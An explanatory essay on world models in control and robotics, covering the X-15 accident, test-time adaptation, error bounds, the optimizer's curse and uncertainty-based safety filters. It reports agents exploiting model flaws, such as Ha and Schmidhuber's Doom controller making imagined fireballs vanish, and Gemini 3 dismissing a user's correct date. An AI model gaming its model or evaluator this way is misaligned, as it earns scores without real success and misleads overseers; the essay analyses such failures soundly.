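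On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. This account combines NASA's *Michael J. Adams* with the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

- At 10:31:07, a minute after launch, an experiment's motor began to arc. The electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes and degraded the controls. Warning lights came on, and the data reaching the ground became erratic.
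- Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, more than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. At the top of the climb it was 15 degrees off. The control room had no display of heading, and at 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams he was in "real good shape".
- At 10:34:01 he reported a spin, at about five times the speed of sound. Nobody had worked out how to recover an X-15 from one. About half a minute later the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive.
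- At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The oscillation prevented it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft broke up, and Adams was killed.

The adaptive controller did not cause the spin. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the arcing experiment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions, and fault both the aircraft's design and ground control for not warning the pilot. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of trouble. They also point to a heavy workload and to an instrument with two display modes, which Adams probably misread. The original accident board suggested that he may have had vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments.

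The controller contributed to the accident after the spin. According to NASA's account, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing once the aircraft had recovered. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the controller's oscillation, which they think Adams could probably have prevented by switching the controller off. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

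The controller's fault in this crash was that it stopped adapting, although people can cite the crash as evidence against adaptation. It held a gain that suited thin air while the air grew thick, and a controller frozen at that gain would have had the same problem. The stronger lesson is that a self-adjusting system needs a simple fallback and a way to engage it within seconds, without relying on an overloaded pilot to remember.

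Better adaptation may be another answer. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, but a modern adaptive controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces recovered. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. One simulated failure is weak evidence for that, especially because the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

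### What freezing costs

A frozen model gradually falls out of date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's language model Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected the date and accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it had access to live information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

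This is one anecdote, and developers can easily fix the problem by giving a model the date. But Gemini 3's weights were the same before and after, so run-time observation corrected the error. Karpathy's earlier statement was also an observation, which the model dismissed because it conflicted with what it had learned. A frozen agent needs current information and has to give it enough weight.

The drawback of freezing is clearer in world models used for control. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, tested several on simulated tasks under changed conditions. One model, which moves a jointed arm to a target, succeeded in 98% of episodes under normal conditions. When the researchers blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted the camera images, the frozen model's success rate fell to 53%.

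### Adapting a world model while it works

Mete and colleagues compared freezing with two kinds of test-time adaptation, in which an agent updates its model during use. The first, an existing method called AdaJEPA, adapts the model for prediction. After each step the agent executes, AdaJEPA makes one small correction so that the model better predicts the last five observed transitions, and then plans again. It restores the original weights when the task ends, so mistakes and forgetting cannot build up from one task to the next.

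The second method, OpTTA, adapts for planning as well. It adjusts the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the same prediction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ measures how far the planner's imagined rollouts end up from the goal, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The second term makes the model optimistic, because it favours parameters under which the candidate plans succeed. The reason for it is that an agent gets data only about the actions it takes. It can predict those perfectly and still be wrong about an untried action that would reach the goal. An optimistic agent tries more, and either succeeds or collects the data that correct it.

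The table gives success rates in percent when each method adapted only the predictor and left the image encoder alone.

| Task and change | Frozen | Adapted for prediction | Adapted for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, corrupted images* | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing objects of new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
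| Mazes, changed mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Moving between two rooms, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

*Result for one of the three world models tested on this task.

Adapting for prediction added an average of 6.9 percentage points across the eight changed settings, and adapting for planning added 13.5. Most of the changes affected only appearance. The mazes are closest to the delivery robot's wet floor because their physics changed. The gains there were small, partly because the frozen model already did well. Both methods did worse than the frozen model on the two-room task. They did slightly worse there even when nothing had changed, and Mete and colleagues do not know why.

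These tasks measure only success, and optimism is risky on a pavement. A delivery robot that adapted this way would favour models in which it gets through the gap in time, and would test them by attempting it. Yet when Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term to make the model pessimistic, success fell below that of plain prediction on both tasks they tried, from 45% to 33% on one and from 71% to 61% on the other. So the adjustment that helps an agent reach its goal may conflict with the caution that protects bystanders. One way to have both is to let only the planner's model adapt, while the safety monitor keeps using a fixed, cautious value for friction.

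### When the surprising input is correct

An agent has to notice a change before it can adapt to it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) scores novelty by the mismatch between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed. A high score can mean that the world has changed, but it can also mean that a sensor has failed. The agent should trust its sensors over its model in the first case and its model over its sensors in the second.

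*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, presents a method for the second case. An agent with several sensors uses the combination that best agrees with its world model's prediction and ignores the rest. An agent with one sensor rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal and cleaning up the image does not help. It then runs on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. In a driving simulator, the researchers added glare, jitter, random noise and other faults to the sensor data. On a four-lane road, the single-sensor method scored higher than the alternatives for every type of fault shown in the paper.

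The tests covered sensor faults, not changes in the world, and the same rule of discarding surprising readings could be dangerous on a wet floor. Suppose the delivery robot starts braking at a speed of 2 metres per second on a mopped floor that its model treats as dry. The model predicts that the robot will stop after 0.34 seconds. The speed sensor shows that it is still moving fast, but the robot discards this reading as too surprising and relies on the prediction. After 0.34 seconds the robot estimates that it has stopped, when it is actually moving at 1.3 metres per second and will slide another 45 centimetres. The outcome could be the same with several sensors, because the rule would discard readings from whichever sensor had detected the slide.

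Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to rejected inputs by doing something conservative, such as pulling over. That is much safer than carrying on as planned, because slowing down is usually right whether the sensor or the model is wrong. The agent should also log the readings it rejects. Random noise tends to scatter, whereas a change in friction produces errors in the same direction at every stop. A pattern can therefore show up in the log even when no single reading is convincing.

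### Changes approved in advance

A developer can take a middle course between freezing a model for good and letting it learn freely, by releasing tested versions and agreeing in advance on what may change. Regulators of medical software have worked this out in some detail. Since a change in US law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a device, such as a program that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. The protocol covers which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, and what results a new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make updates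 within it without a new application.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. Changes that the provider planned in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also monitor the system throughout its life and guard against feedback loops, in which its biased outputs become inputs for its later learning. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is more relevant to the delivery robot. It requires that a machine whose behaviour evolves stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at any time.

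For the delivery robot, such a plan might let engineers update the friction estimate once a month, within fixed limits. Each new version would have to predict a stored set of wet and dry stops, which would expose forgetting, and then pass physical braking tests. A few robots would run it first, and the company would go back to the old version if real stops were longer than predicted. Monthly updates would also give a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day enough time to collect the 30,000 trips of evidence that it could not collect with nightly retraining.

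A plan can cover only the changes that somebody thought of. If the robot's sensors can't detect glass bus shelters, that is a new problem and needs a new assessment. Plans also work poorly for a method like AdaJEPA, which changes the model after every step, because nobody can test each version. A regulator would have to approve the updating procedure itself. Rohrs and colleagues showed how such a procedure can appear to improve until it fails, so tests of the procedure would need to include small, persistent disturbances and run for much longer than an ordinary trip.

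## How prediction errors grow and how planning seeks them out

A world model is always a little wrong, whether engineers freeze it or keep updating it, and the agent relies on it to choose between plans. Small errors add up over the length of a plan. The planner also tends to pick plans that the model overrates, so the errors in the plans it picks are worse than the average error.

### From one wrong step to a wrong total

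Suppose the delivery robot earns between 0 and 1 point at every step, and its world model has the exact point value of each situation. The model's only error is in predicting what happens next, where it puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes for every situation and action. How far off can its forecast of the total points be for a plan of $H$ steps?

1. At each step, the model's rollout and the real trip have at least a 99% chance of continuing in the same way.
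2. Once they part, they may never meet again. In the worst case, the rollout earns 1 point at every remaining step and the real robot earns nothing.
3. If they part right after the first step, the gap can be as large as $H-1$ points. If they part after the second step, it can be $H-2$, and so on down to 1.
4. Each of these partings has a probability of at most 1%, so the expected gap is at most 0.01 times the sum $(H-1) + (H-2) + \dots + 1$.

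In general, if $V$ is the expected total in the world, $\hat{V}$ is the total the model predicts, and $\epsilon$ is the error per step, then

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \epsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The bound on the error is 0.45 of a possible 10 points for a ten-step plan and 12.25 of a possible 50 for a fifty-step plan, so it grows about 27 times larger when the plan is five times as long.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts some errors twice, because a rollout that has already parted from reality cannot part from it again. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ of the probability still matches. Adding up the rest gives a smaller bound,

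$$H - \frac{1-(1-\epsilon)^H}{\epsilon}.$$

The table compares the two for an error of 1% per step.

| Steps | Highest possible total | Simple bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 10.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113 |

The correction hardly matters for short plans. For long ones, the simple bound becomes useless and the better one is merely bad.

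Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the second bound, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions. For the delivery robot, the example is a 1% chance at every step of an accident after which it never earns another point, and the robot's model leaves this accident out. Over fifty steps the model predicts 50 points, but the robot averages 39.5. The worst case is therefore a permanent consequence that the model omits, which is also a fair description of the harm that safety is concerned with.

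The loss can double when the robot uses the model to choose a plan, because the model's predicted score may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. With fifty steps, the chosen plan could score up to 21 points below the best one.

Most real errors do much less damage than this. Many mispredicted details, such as the colour of a passing van, don't affect the reward, and some errors cancel out. Most importantly, systems often recover. If the robot misjudges a kerb but is back on course three steps later, each error loses it at most 3 points instead of all the points that remain, and the bound for fifty steps falls from 12.25 to about 1.4. Replanning from new observations has a similar effect, as it did for the trailer.

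However, the bound requires an error of at most 1% wherever the plan goes. Engineers usually measure average error on recorded data, and in the late-braking example of Ross and Bagnell's bound, an error of 0.1% on that data can become 20% in use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that sharper mathematics won't help much more, and that improvement must come from changing what the model learns to get right.

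### Short rollouts from real situations

One way to reduce the error from long rollouts is to use short ones instead. Under the simple bound, one fifty-step rollout can be wrong by 12.25 points, while ten five-step rollouts, each starting from a situation that really occurred, can be wrong by 0.10 points each, or 1 point altogether.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a training method on this idea, called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It repeats four steps:

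1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train several world models on everything recorded so far.
3. Pick recorded situations at random and roll the models forward a few steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions.
4. Improve the policy on these short rollouts.

With MBPO, the length of a rollout no longer depends on the length of the task. On simulated robots with tasks of 1,000 steps, MBPO did about as well as the best methods without a model and learned much faster. A four-legged robot trained with MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as one trained with a leading competing method did after 3 million.

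Janner and colleagues then varied the length of the rollouts for a hopping robot. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step rollouts throughout training kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the hopping robot's scores in the model closely followed its scores in the environment, so the policy seemed not to be exploiting the model. For the other robots, the model tended to underestimate reward.

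The theory was less encouraging than the experiments. Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case bound under which, taken literally, the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model. To justify any use of it, they had to measure how quickly its error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had gathered the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which gives some support to the view that a model trained on a large record generalises to nearby behaviour.

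Rollouts shouldn't always be short, because shortening one moves part of the error from the world model to the estimate of reward after the rollout ends. MBPO could correct a bad estimate by trying the policy in the real environment. Neubay needed such long rollouts because an agent with a fixed record can't do this.

### The best-looking plan out of a hundred

So far, the plan has been fixed in advance. A planner compares many plans, which introduces bias even if the model is unbiased.

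Suppose a planner scores 100 plans that are all worth zero. The model's scores are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. About half the plans will score too high and half too low. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which will average about 2.5 even though the plan is worth zero.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. The disappointment grows with the number of options. When every option has a true value of zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85 among three options, about 2 among thirty (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*), and about 3.9 among 10,000. Searching through more plans therefore makes the forecast for the winning plan less trustworthy, even though the model hasn't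 changed.

Having a good plan in the set does not necessarily solve the problem. If one of the 100 plans is really worth 1 point and the other 99 are worth nothing, the planner picks the good one only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, prediction errors make at least one worthless plan look better.

Errors are also larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the delivery robot compares 90 gentle-braking plans, which its logs cover well, with 10 late-braking plans, which they hardly cover. All 100 plans are equally good, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for gentle braking and 1 for late braking. The highest-scoring gentle plan will then be overrated by about 0.25 and the highest-scoring late-braking plan by about 1.5. The robot will brake late more than 99 times in 100, only because its model has little data on late braking and so makes larger errors when scoring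 it.

Model exploitation is the tendency of an optimiser to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Selecting for high scores is enough to cause this, because where the true differences between plans are small, a high score mostly reflects a large error in the plan's favour. Real planners make this worse than random picking would, because they sample new plans around the ones that scored well. If an error makes one region of plans look attractive, the search moves into that region.

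Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each plan's score with a prior belief about the plan's value, so that noisy scores count for less. If plans typically differ in true value by as much as the scores err, every score should move halfway to the average. Pessimism, which subtracts more from the scores of plans with less data behind them, has much the same effect. Both remedies require an idea of how large the errors are for each plan.

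### The agent that put out imaginary fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation is Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, which trained inside its own simulations of a scenario from the game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

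Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the action and a memory of earlier events. The researchers then trained a small controller in the imagined game and put it into the real one.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the tricks worked in the model. The controller's movements led to situations unlike those in the random play the model was trained on, so its predictions there were wrong. The controller also received the predictor's internal memory as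 an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's variables.

The remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation draws from that range. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely outcome. At a high temperature, fireballs move unpredictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The table gives the average scores.

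| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent was nearly perfect in imagination but slightly worse than random play in reality. At a temperature of 1.15, its real score was higher than its imagined one and well above 820, the previous best on the public leaderboard. Extra randomness helps because a trick that depends on a precise flaw in the model stops working reliably when the model's behaviour varies. Too much randomness leaves the agent little to learn, as the last temperature shows, although that policy's real scores also varied much less from game to game.

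At the lowest temperature, the simulation also fails in a simpler way. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters there never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulation never switched from "no fireball" to "fireball". A controller could survive there without exploiting a flaw. The imagined score doesn't distinguish exploitation from a missing danger, but the two need different fixes. Making the model noisier can discourage exploitation, while a missing danger has to be added to the simulation.

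*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, says such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Someone who saw only the imagined scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, the setting that scored worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the good setting by running each policy through 100 episodes of the real game, so they used real feedback to tune the agent even though it trained without new data.

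### Predicted grasps and real ones

The Doom model was tiny by current standards, and today's video models make far more convincing predictions. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether those predictions are also correct. They collected 335 recordings of human hands and two kinds of robot doing four jobs: picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening or closing drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the recordings that people controlled, roughly 40% of the attempts fail.

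Each of seven world models received the first image and the full sequence of recorded actions, then generated the rest of the video in open loop. The researchers scored how well each video matched the real recording on the physical outcome of the attempt, the positions of the arm and the objects over time, and the appearance of the areas where they touched. The table gives the average of the three scores, out of 100, for the five models tested on AgiBot's G2 robot.

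| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Every model got worse with time, and the later part of each episode must be worse than the right-hand column suggests, because that column includes the first 30 seconds. The ranking also changed. Cosmos 3 fell from second over 30 seconds to last over whole episodes, while IRASim rose from last to second, so a short test can be a poor guide to choosing a model for long tasks. GE-Sim 2.0 led over both durations, but its developers had trained its core on a close relative of this robot. On a different robot, its lead over the first 30 seconds was 7 points instead of 20.

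The kind of mistake the models made is more worrying than their scores. They were consistently better at predicting arms than objects. In one example, the real gripper closes and misses the fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up. In another, the predicted arm follows nearly the right path but leaves open a drawer that the real robot closed. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for arm position and 45 for object position. This is because the recorded commands largely determine where the arm goes, while what happens to an object depends on contact, friction and differences of a few millimetres.

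A planner using such a model would have trouble telling a good grasp from a near miss, since the model might predict that both end with the fruit in the gripper. The adaptation data for the G2 was meant to prevent this, and failed or clumsy attempts made up about a fifth of each episode. That was evidently not enough, though the benchmark doesn't show whether more failures would have fixed the problem.

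Duan and colleagues did not let an agent plan with the models, so the results measure prediction errors but not how planning would exploit them. A robot that looks again every second also does not need an accurate two-minute prediction. The benchmark is more relevant to imagination training and to companies that want to evaluate a policy inside a world model instead of on a robot. For those uses, a model that predicts success where the robot would fail is about the most dangerous kind, because it makes a careless policy look good.

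### Why prediction error is a poor guide to success

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues found in *stable-worldmodel* (May 2026) that measuring a world model's prediction error is a poor way to decide whether it is ready to deploy. Their task was Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Before acting, the planner sampled 300 candidate plans, kept the best 30 and sampled again around them, repeating this process 30 times.

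The researchers ran 256 trials in each of four conditions that were progressively less like the training data. The first used expert recordings from the training set, the second used new expert recordings, the third used situations from random behaviour, and the fourth added changes in colour, shape, size and background. Prediction error rose from one condition to the next. But within each condition, the errors in successful and failed trials largely overlapped for both world models they examined, so the error in a trial was a poor indicator of whether the plan had worked.

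This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which guarantees that if the model's error is tiny everywhere, its forecast of a plan's value will be close to the true value. The lemma does not imply that a larger error leads to a worse choice, because an error affects the choice only if it changes how plans compare.

When the delivery robot brakes from 2 metres per second on a mopped floor, its model predicts a stopping distance of 34 centimetres, but the true distance is 102. If the nearest obstacle is 3 metres away, this 68-centimetre error is harmless because the robot stops in time either way. On a dry floor, worn brakes might lengthen the true stopping distance to 36 centimetres. If the model still predicts 34 and an obstacle is 35 centimetres away, the error is only 2 centimetres, but the robot hits the obstacle. An average of the two errors would mostly reflect the harmless one.

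The link is also weak for less obvious reasons. The usual measure averages over everything the model predicts, so a badly predicted background can add more to the error than a slightly misplaced fruit. It also covers only the plan the agent carried out, so it doesn't count cases where the model wrongly rejected a plan that would have worked. And a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to prediction. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner failed with a perfect simulator because it did not look far enough ahead.

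Maes and colleagues think the failures come more from unfamiliar inputs than from the size of the error. One of their models, LeWM, succeeded in 94% of trials that began from expert data and 51% of trials that began from random behaviour. When they changed a single feature, success fell to between 6% and 32%. Changing the background colour reduced success the most, even though it doesn't affect how a block moves.

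Another result from the platform looks like a current case of exploitation. TD-MPC2 normally alternates between training and collecting fresh experience. When it learned only from the fixed expert recordings, it succeeded in 12% of Push-T trials, compared with 75% for a policy that simply imitated the experts. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the data and that its predictor wrongly predicted they would work. This is a conjecture, but the example of the 90 gentle plans and the 10 late-braking ones would lead us to expect it.

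### What each position can take from this

People who think past data can be enough have good reason to prefer short plans and frequent observation. Over five steps, an error of 1% per step lowers the score by at most a tenth of a point out of 5, so decent past data may be all a robot needs if it observes again soon. But a low prediction error on held-out data doesn't prove that the past data was sufficient. The better test is to execute the plans the agent chooses, and to include attempts that fail.

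The optimiser's curse is the strongest argument for caution, and the caution needed grows with the number of plans compared. A penalty that suits a planner comparing 100 plans is too small for one comparing 10,000. Chen and colleagues' penalty accounts for this by growing slowly with the number of possible actions. For those who rely on proof, the simulation lemma implies that guarantees are much easier to keep over short horizons. The Simplex monitor has to predict only the next tenth of a second and the braking that follows, however long the trip is.

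Those who think feedback cannot be removed argue that every new observation returns the rollout to a real situation before errors can grow. The Doom result also supports them, because only real games exposed the worst policy. Yet 100 episodes per setting were enough to expose it, and the controller didn't keep learning afterwards. The result therefore supports feedback before deployment at least as much as it supports feedback that never ends.

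A frozen world model keeps all its errors, and a planner can keep finding ones it hadn't exploited before. If an engineer gives the delivery robot a faster processor, so that it compares 10,000 plans instead of 100, its weights are the same as on the day of the test, but it may behave in ways that nobody has tested. A new goal could have the same effect. An operator who freezes a model for safety should therefore also freeze the planner's search budget and scoring rule, or repeat the tests when either changes. A policy that trained in imagination and no longer plans is easier to handle, because it learned to exploit any flaws before the test began, and the test has a chance of catching them.

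## Whether a model can tell from the inside that it is wrong

If a world model could flag each bad prediction before the robot acted on it, most of its errors would be harmless, because the robot could slow down or stop. Uncertainty penalties, halt states and Neubay's rule for ending a rollout all depend on such a warning. The warning has to come from inside the model, because the planner needs it before the robot acts, when there is no real outcome to compare with the prediction.

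### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose the delivery robot's logs contain only dry floors. Tomorrow's corridor could be dry too, or somebody could have mopped it and left water that doesn't show in the camera image. The logs are the same in both cases, so training produces the same model, apart from random variation unrelated to the floor. The camera image at the corridor entrance is also the same, so any signal the robot computes from its model and that image will have the same value whether the floor is wet or dry.

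If a change shows up in neither the past data nor the current input, an alarm's detection rate for it equals the false-alarm rate, whatever formula the alarm uses. For example, if a mopped corridor gives the model the same input as a dry one, an alarm that goes off in 5% of dry corridors will also go off in 5% of mopped ones. An engineer who knows that people mop floors can build in a safety margin, but that knowledge comes from outside the model.

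This argument doesn't rule out useful alarms. For example, a signal can detect that a glass bus shelter looks unlike anything in the logs. But the signal measures how unfamiliar the input is, not whether the prediction is wrong. The robot may still accurately predict its stopping distance on an unfamiliar carpet.

### Why several models may disagree, or not

The usual measure of unfamiliarity is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights. The networks end up with similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their predictions depend on chance differences in training and tend to spread out.

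For example, five networks might predict stopping distances of 33, 34, 34, 34 and 35 centimetres for an empty robot at full speed, because the logs contain thousands of such stops. With a full cargo box, which appears in only three stops, they might predict 33, 38, 41, 46 and 52 centimetres. The robot can treat the wider spread as a reason to slow down.

Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence, because they share their data and usually their design. If all five model stopping distance as rising in a straight line with speed, their predictions can agree closely and all be wrong.

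A single network's own confidence can be worse still. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of image classifier. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving far enough in any direction leads into a last region that goes on forever. In that region, the score of one class almost always pulls steadily ahead of the others. If the lead over a single rival is $m$, the network's confidence is

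$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which is 88% for a lead of 2, 99.3% for a lead of 5, and approaches 100% as the lead grows. The network is therefore most confident where it has no data at all.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel brightness is bounded. But the problem also appeared on ordinary images. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. Hein and colleagues then trained the network to have low confidence on random noise. Its confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on photographs of other kinds of objects it stayed at 76%. So training on noise did little to lower confidence on inputs that resembled the real data.

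An ensemble improves on this because each network extrapolates along a different straight line beyond the data, and the lines usually diverge. This helps only if the input moves away from the data.

### Signals that track real error

The best evidence for internal signals dates from June 2026. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to Atari games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters, built largely like Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but does not match reality. They describe three kinds and developed a signal with each in mind:

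1. The model distorts the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may reproduce the walls of a different maze from its training data. The signal turns a predicted frame's numbers into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the numbers changed.
2. The model ignores the action, so the rollout would look much the same whatever the agent did. The signal measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps of noise removal.
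3. The rollout departs from the rules of the world, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. The signal repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the spread. It resembles ensemble disagreement but needs only one model.

All three signals rise with the amount of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided them by it. They then compared the signals with the quality of real rollouts on about 9,000 held-out sequences. Each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that the signal ranked the sequences perfectly.

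The table shows how well the signals separate failures from successes. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A rollout "diverges" if it is no better than repeating the last real frame.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability while removing noise | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread across random noise | 0.87 | 0.93 |
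| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The amount of motion alone detected divergence about as well as the three signals did. This may be partly due to how divergence is defined, since repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing the signals by motion raises them in those same scenes. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, which matters more to a planner.

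Hansen and Wang also used the first signal to decide which data to collect. The agent imagined several action sequences, carried out the one with the highest predicted hallucination, and recorded what happened. Retraining the model on 50 such trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks raised its average planning score from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from experts or human players raised it to 0.36, while data from random actions lowered it to 0.23. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the small differences are uncertain.

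This supports the view that many hallucinations come from poor coverage and that a model can help locate the gaps. But the collection method targets situations where the model is likely to be wrong, so on a pavement it would need the same precautions as DAgger's early rounds. The main test also used new recordings of the training tasks, so it shows little about hidden changes in physics.

These signals can also show which part of a prediction is wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a video model that learns to estimate its confidence in each region of the picture. In one rollout, a robot picks up a carrot that has appeared out of nowhere, and the confidence map marks the hallucination as uncertain.

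### Turning disagreement into a safety filter

A warning is useful only if the robot has something safe to do about it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe that connects the two. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a dangerous area. When the model predicts a drive into that area, the imagined car suddenly jumps to a safe place. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss this, because the safe place is familiar. UNISafe therefore scores the step from one state to the next:

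$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution of next states that network $k$ predicts, $K$ is the number of networks, and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The second term subtracts the randomness that the networks themselves predict. Suppose two networks predict stopping distances 10 centimetres apart. If each predicts random variation of about 2 centimetres, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. If each predicts variation of 10 centimetres, the same gap scores only 0.12.

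The filter then works as follows:

1. Seo and colleagues set a threshold that most held-out recordings of familiar behaviour stay below.
2. Inside the world model, any step above the threshold counts as a failure, like a visible accident.
3. A fallback policy trains in imagination to avoid both kinds of failure. A safety score learns how close the robot would come to failing if it used the fallback from a given state.
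4. On the real robot, the filter checks each proposed action and hands control to the fallback if the score is too low.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 |
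| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| The same, without removing expected randomness | 54 | 18 | 28 |

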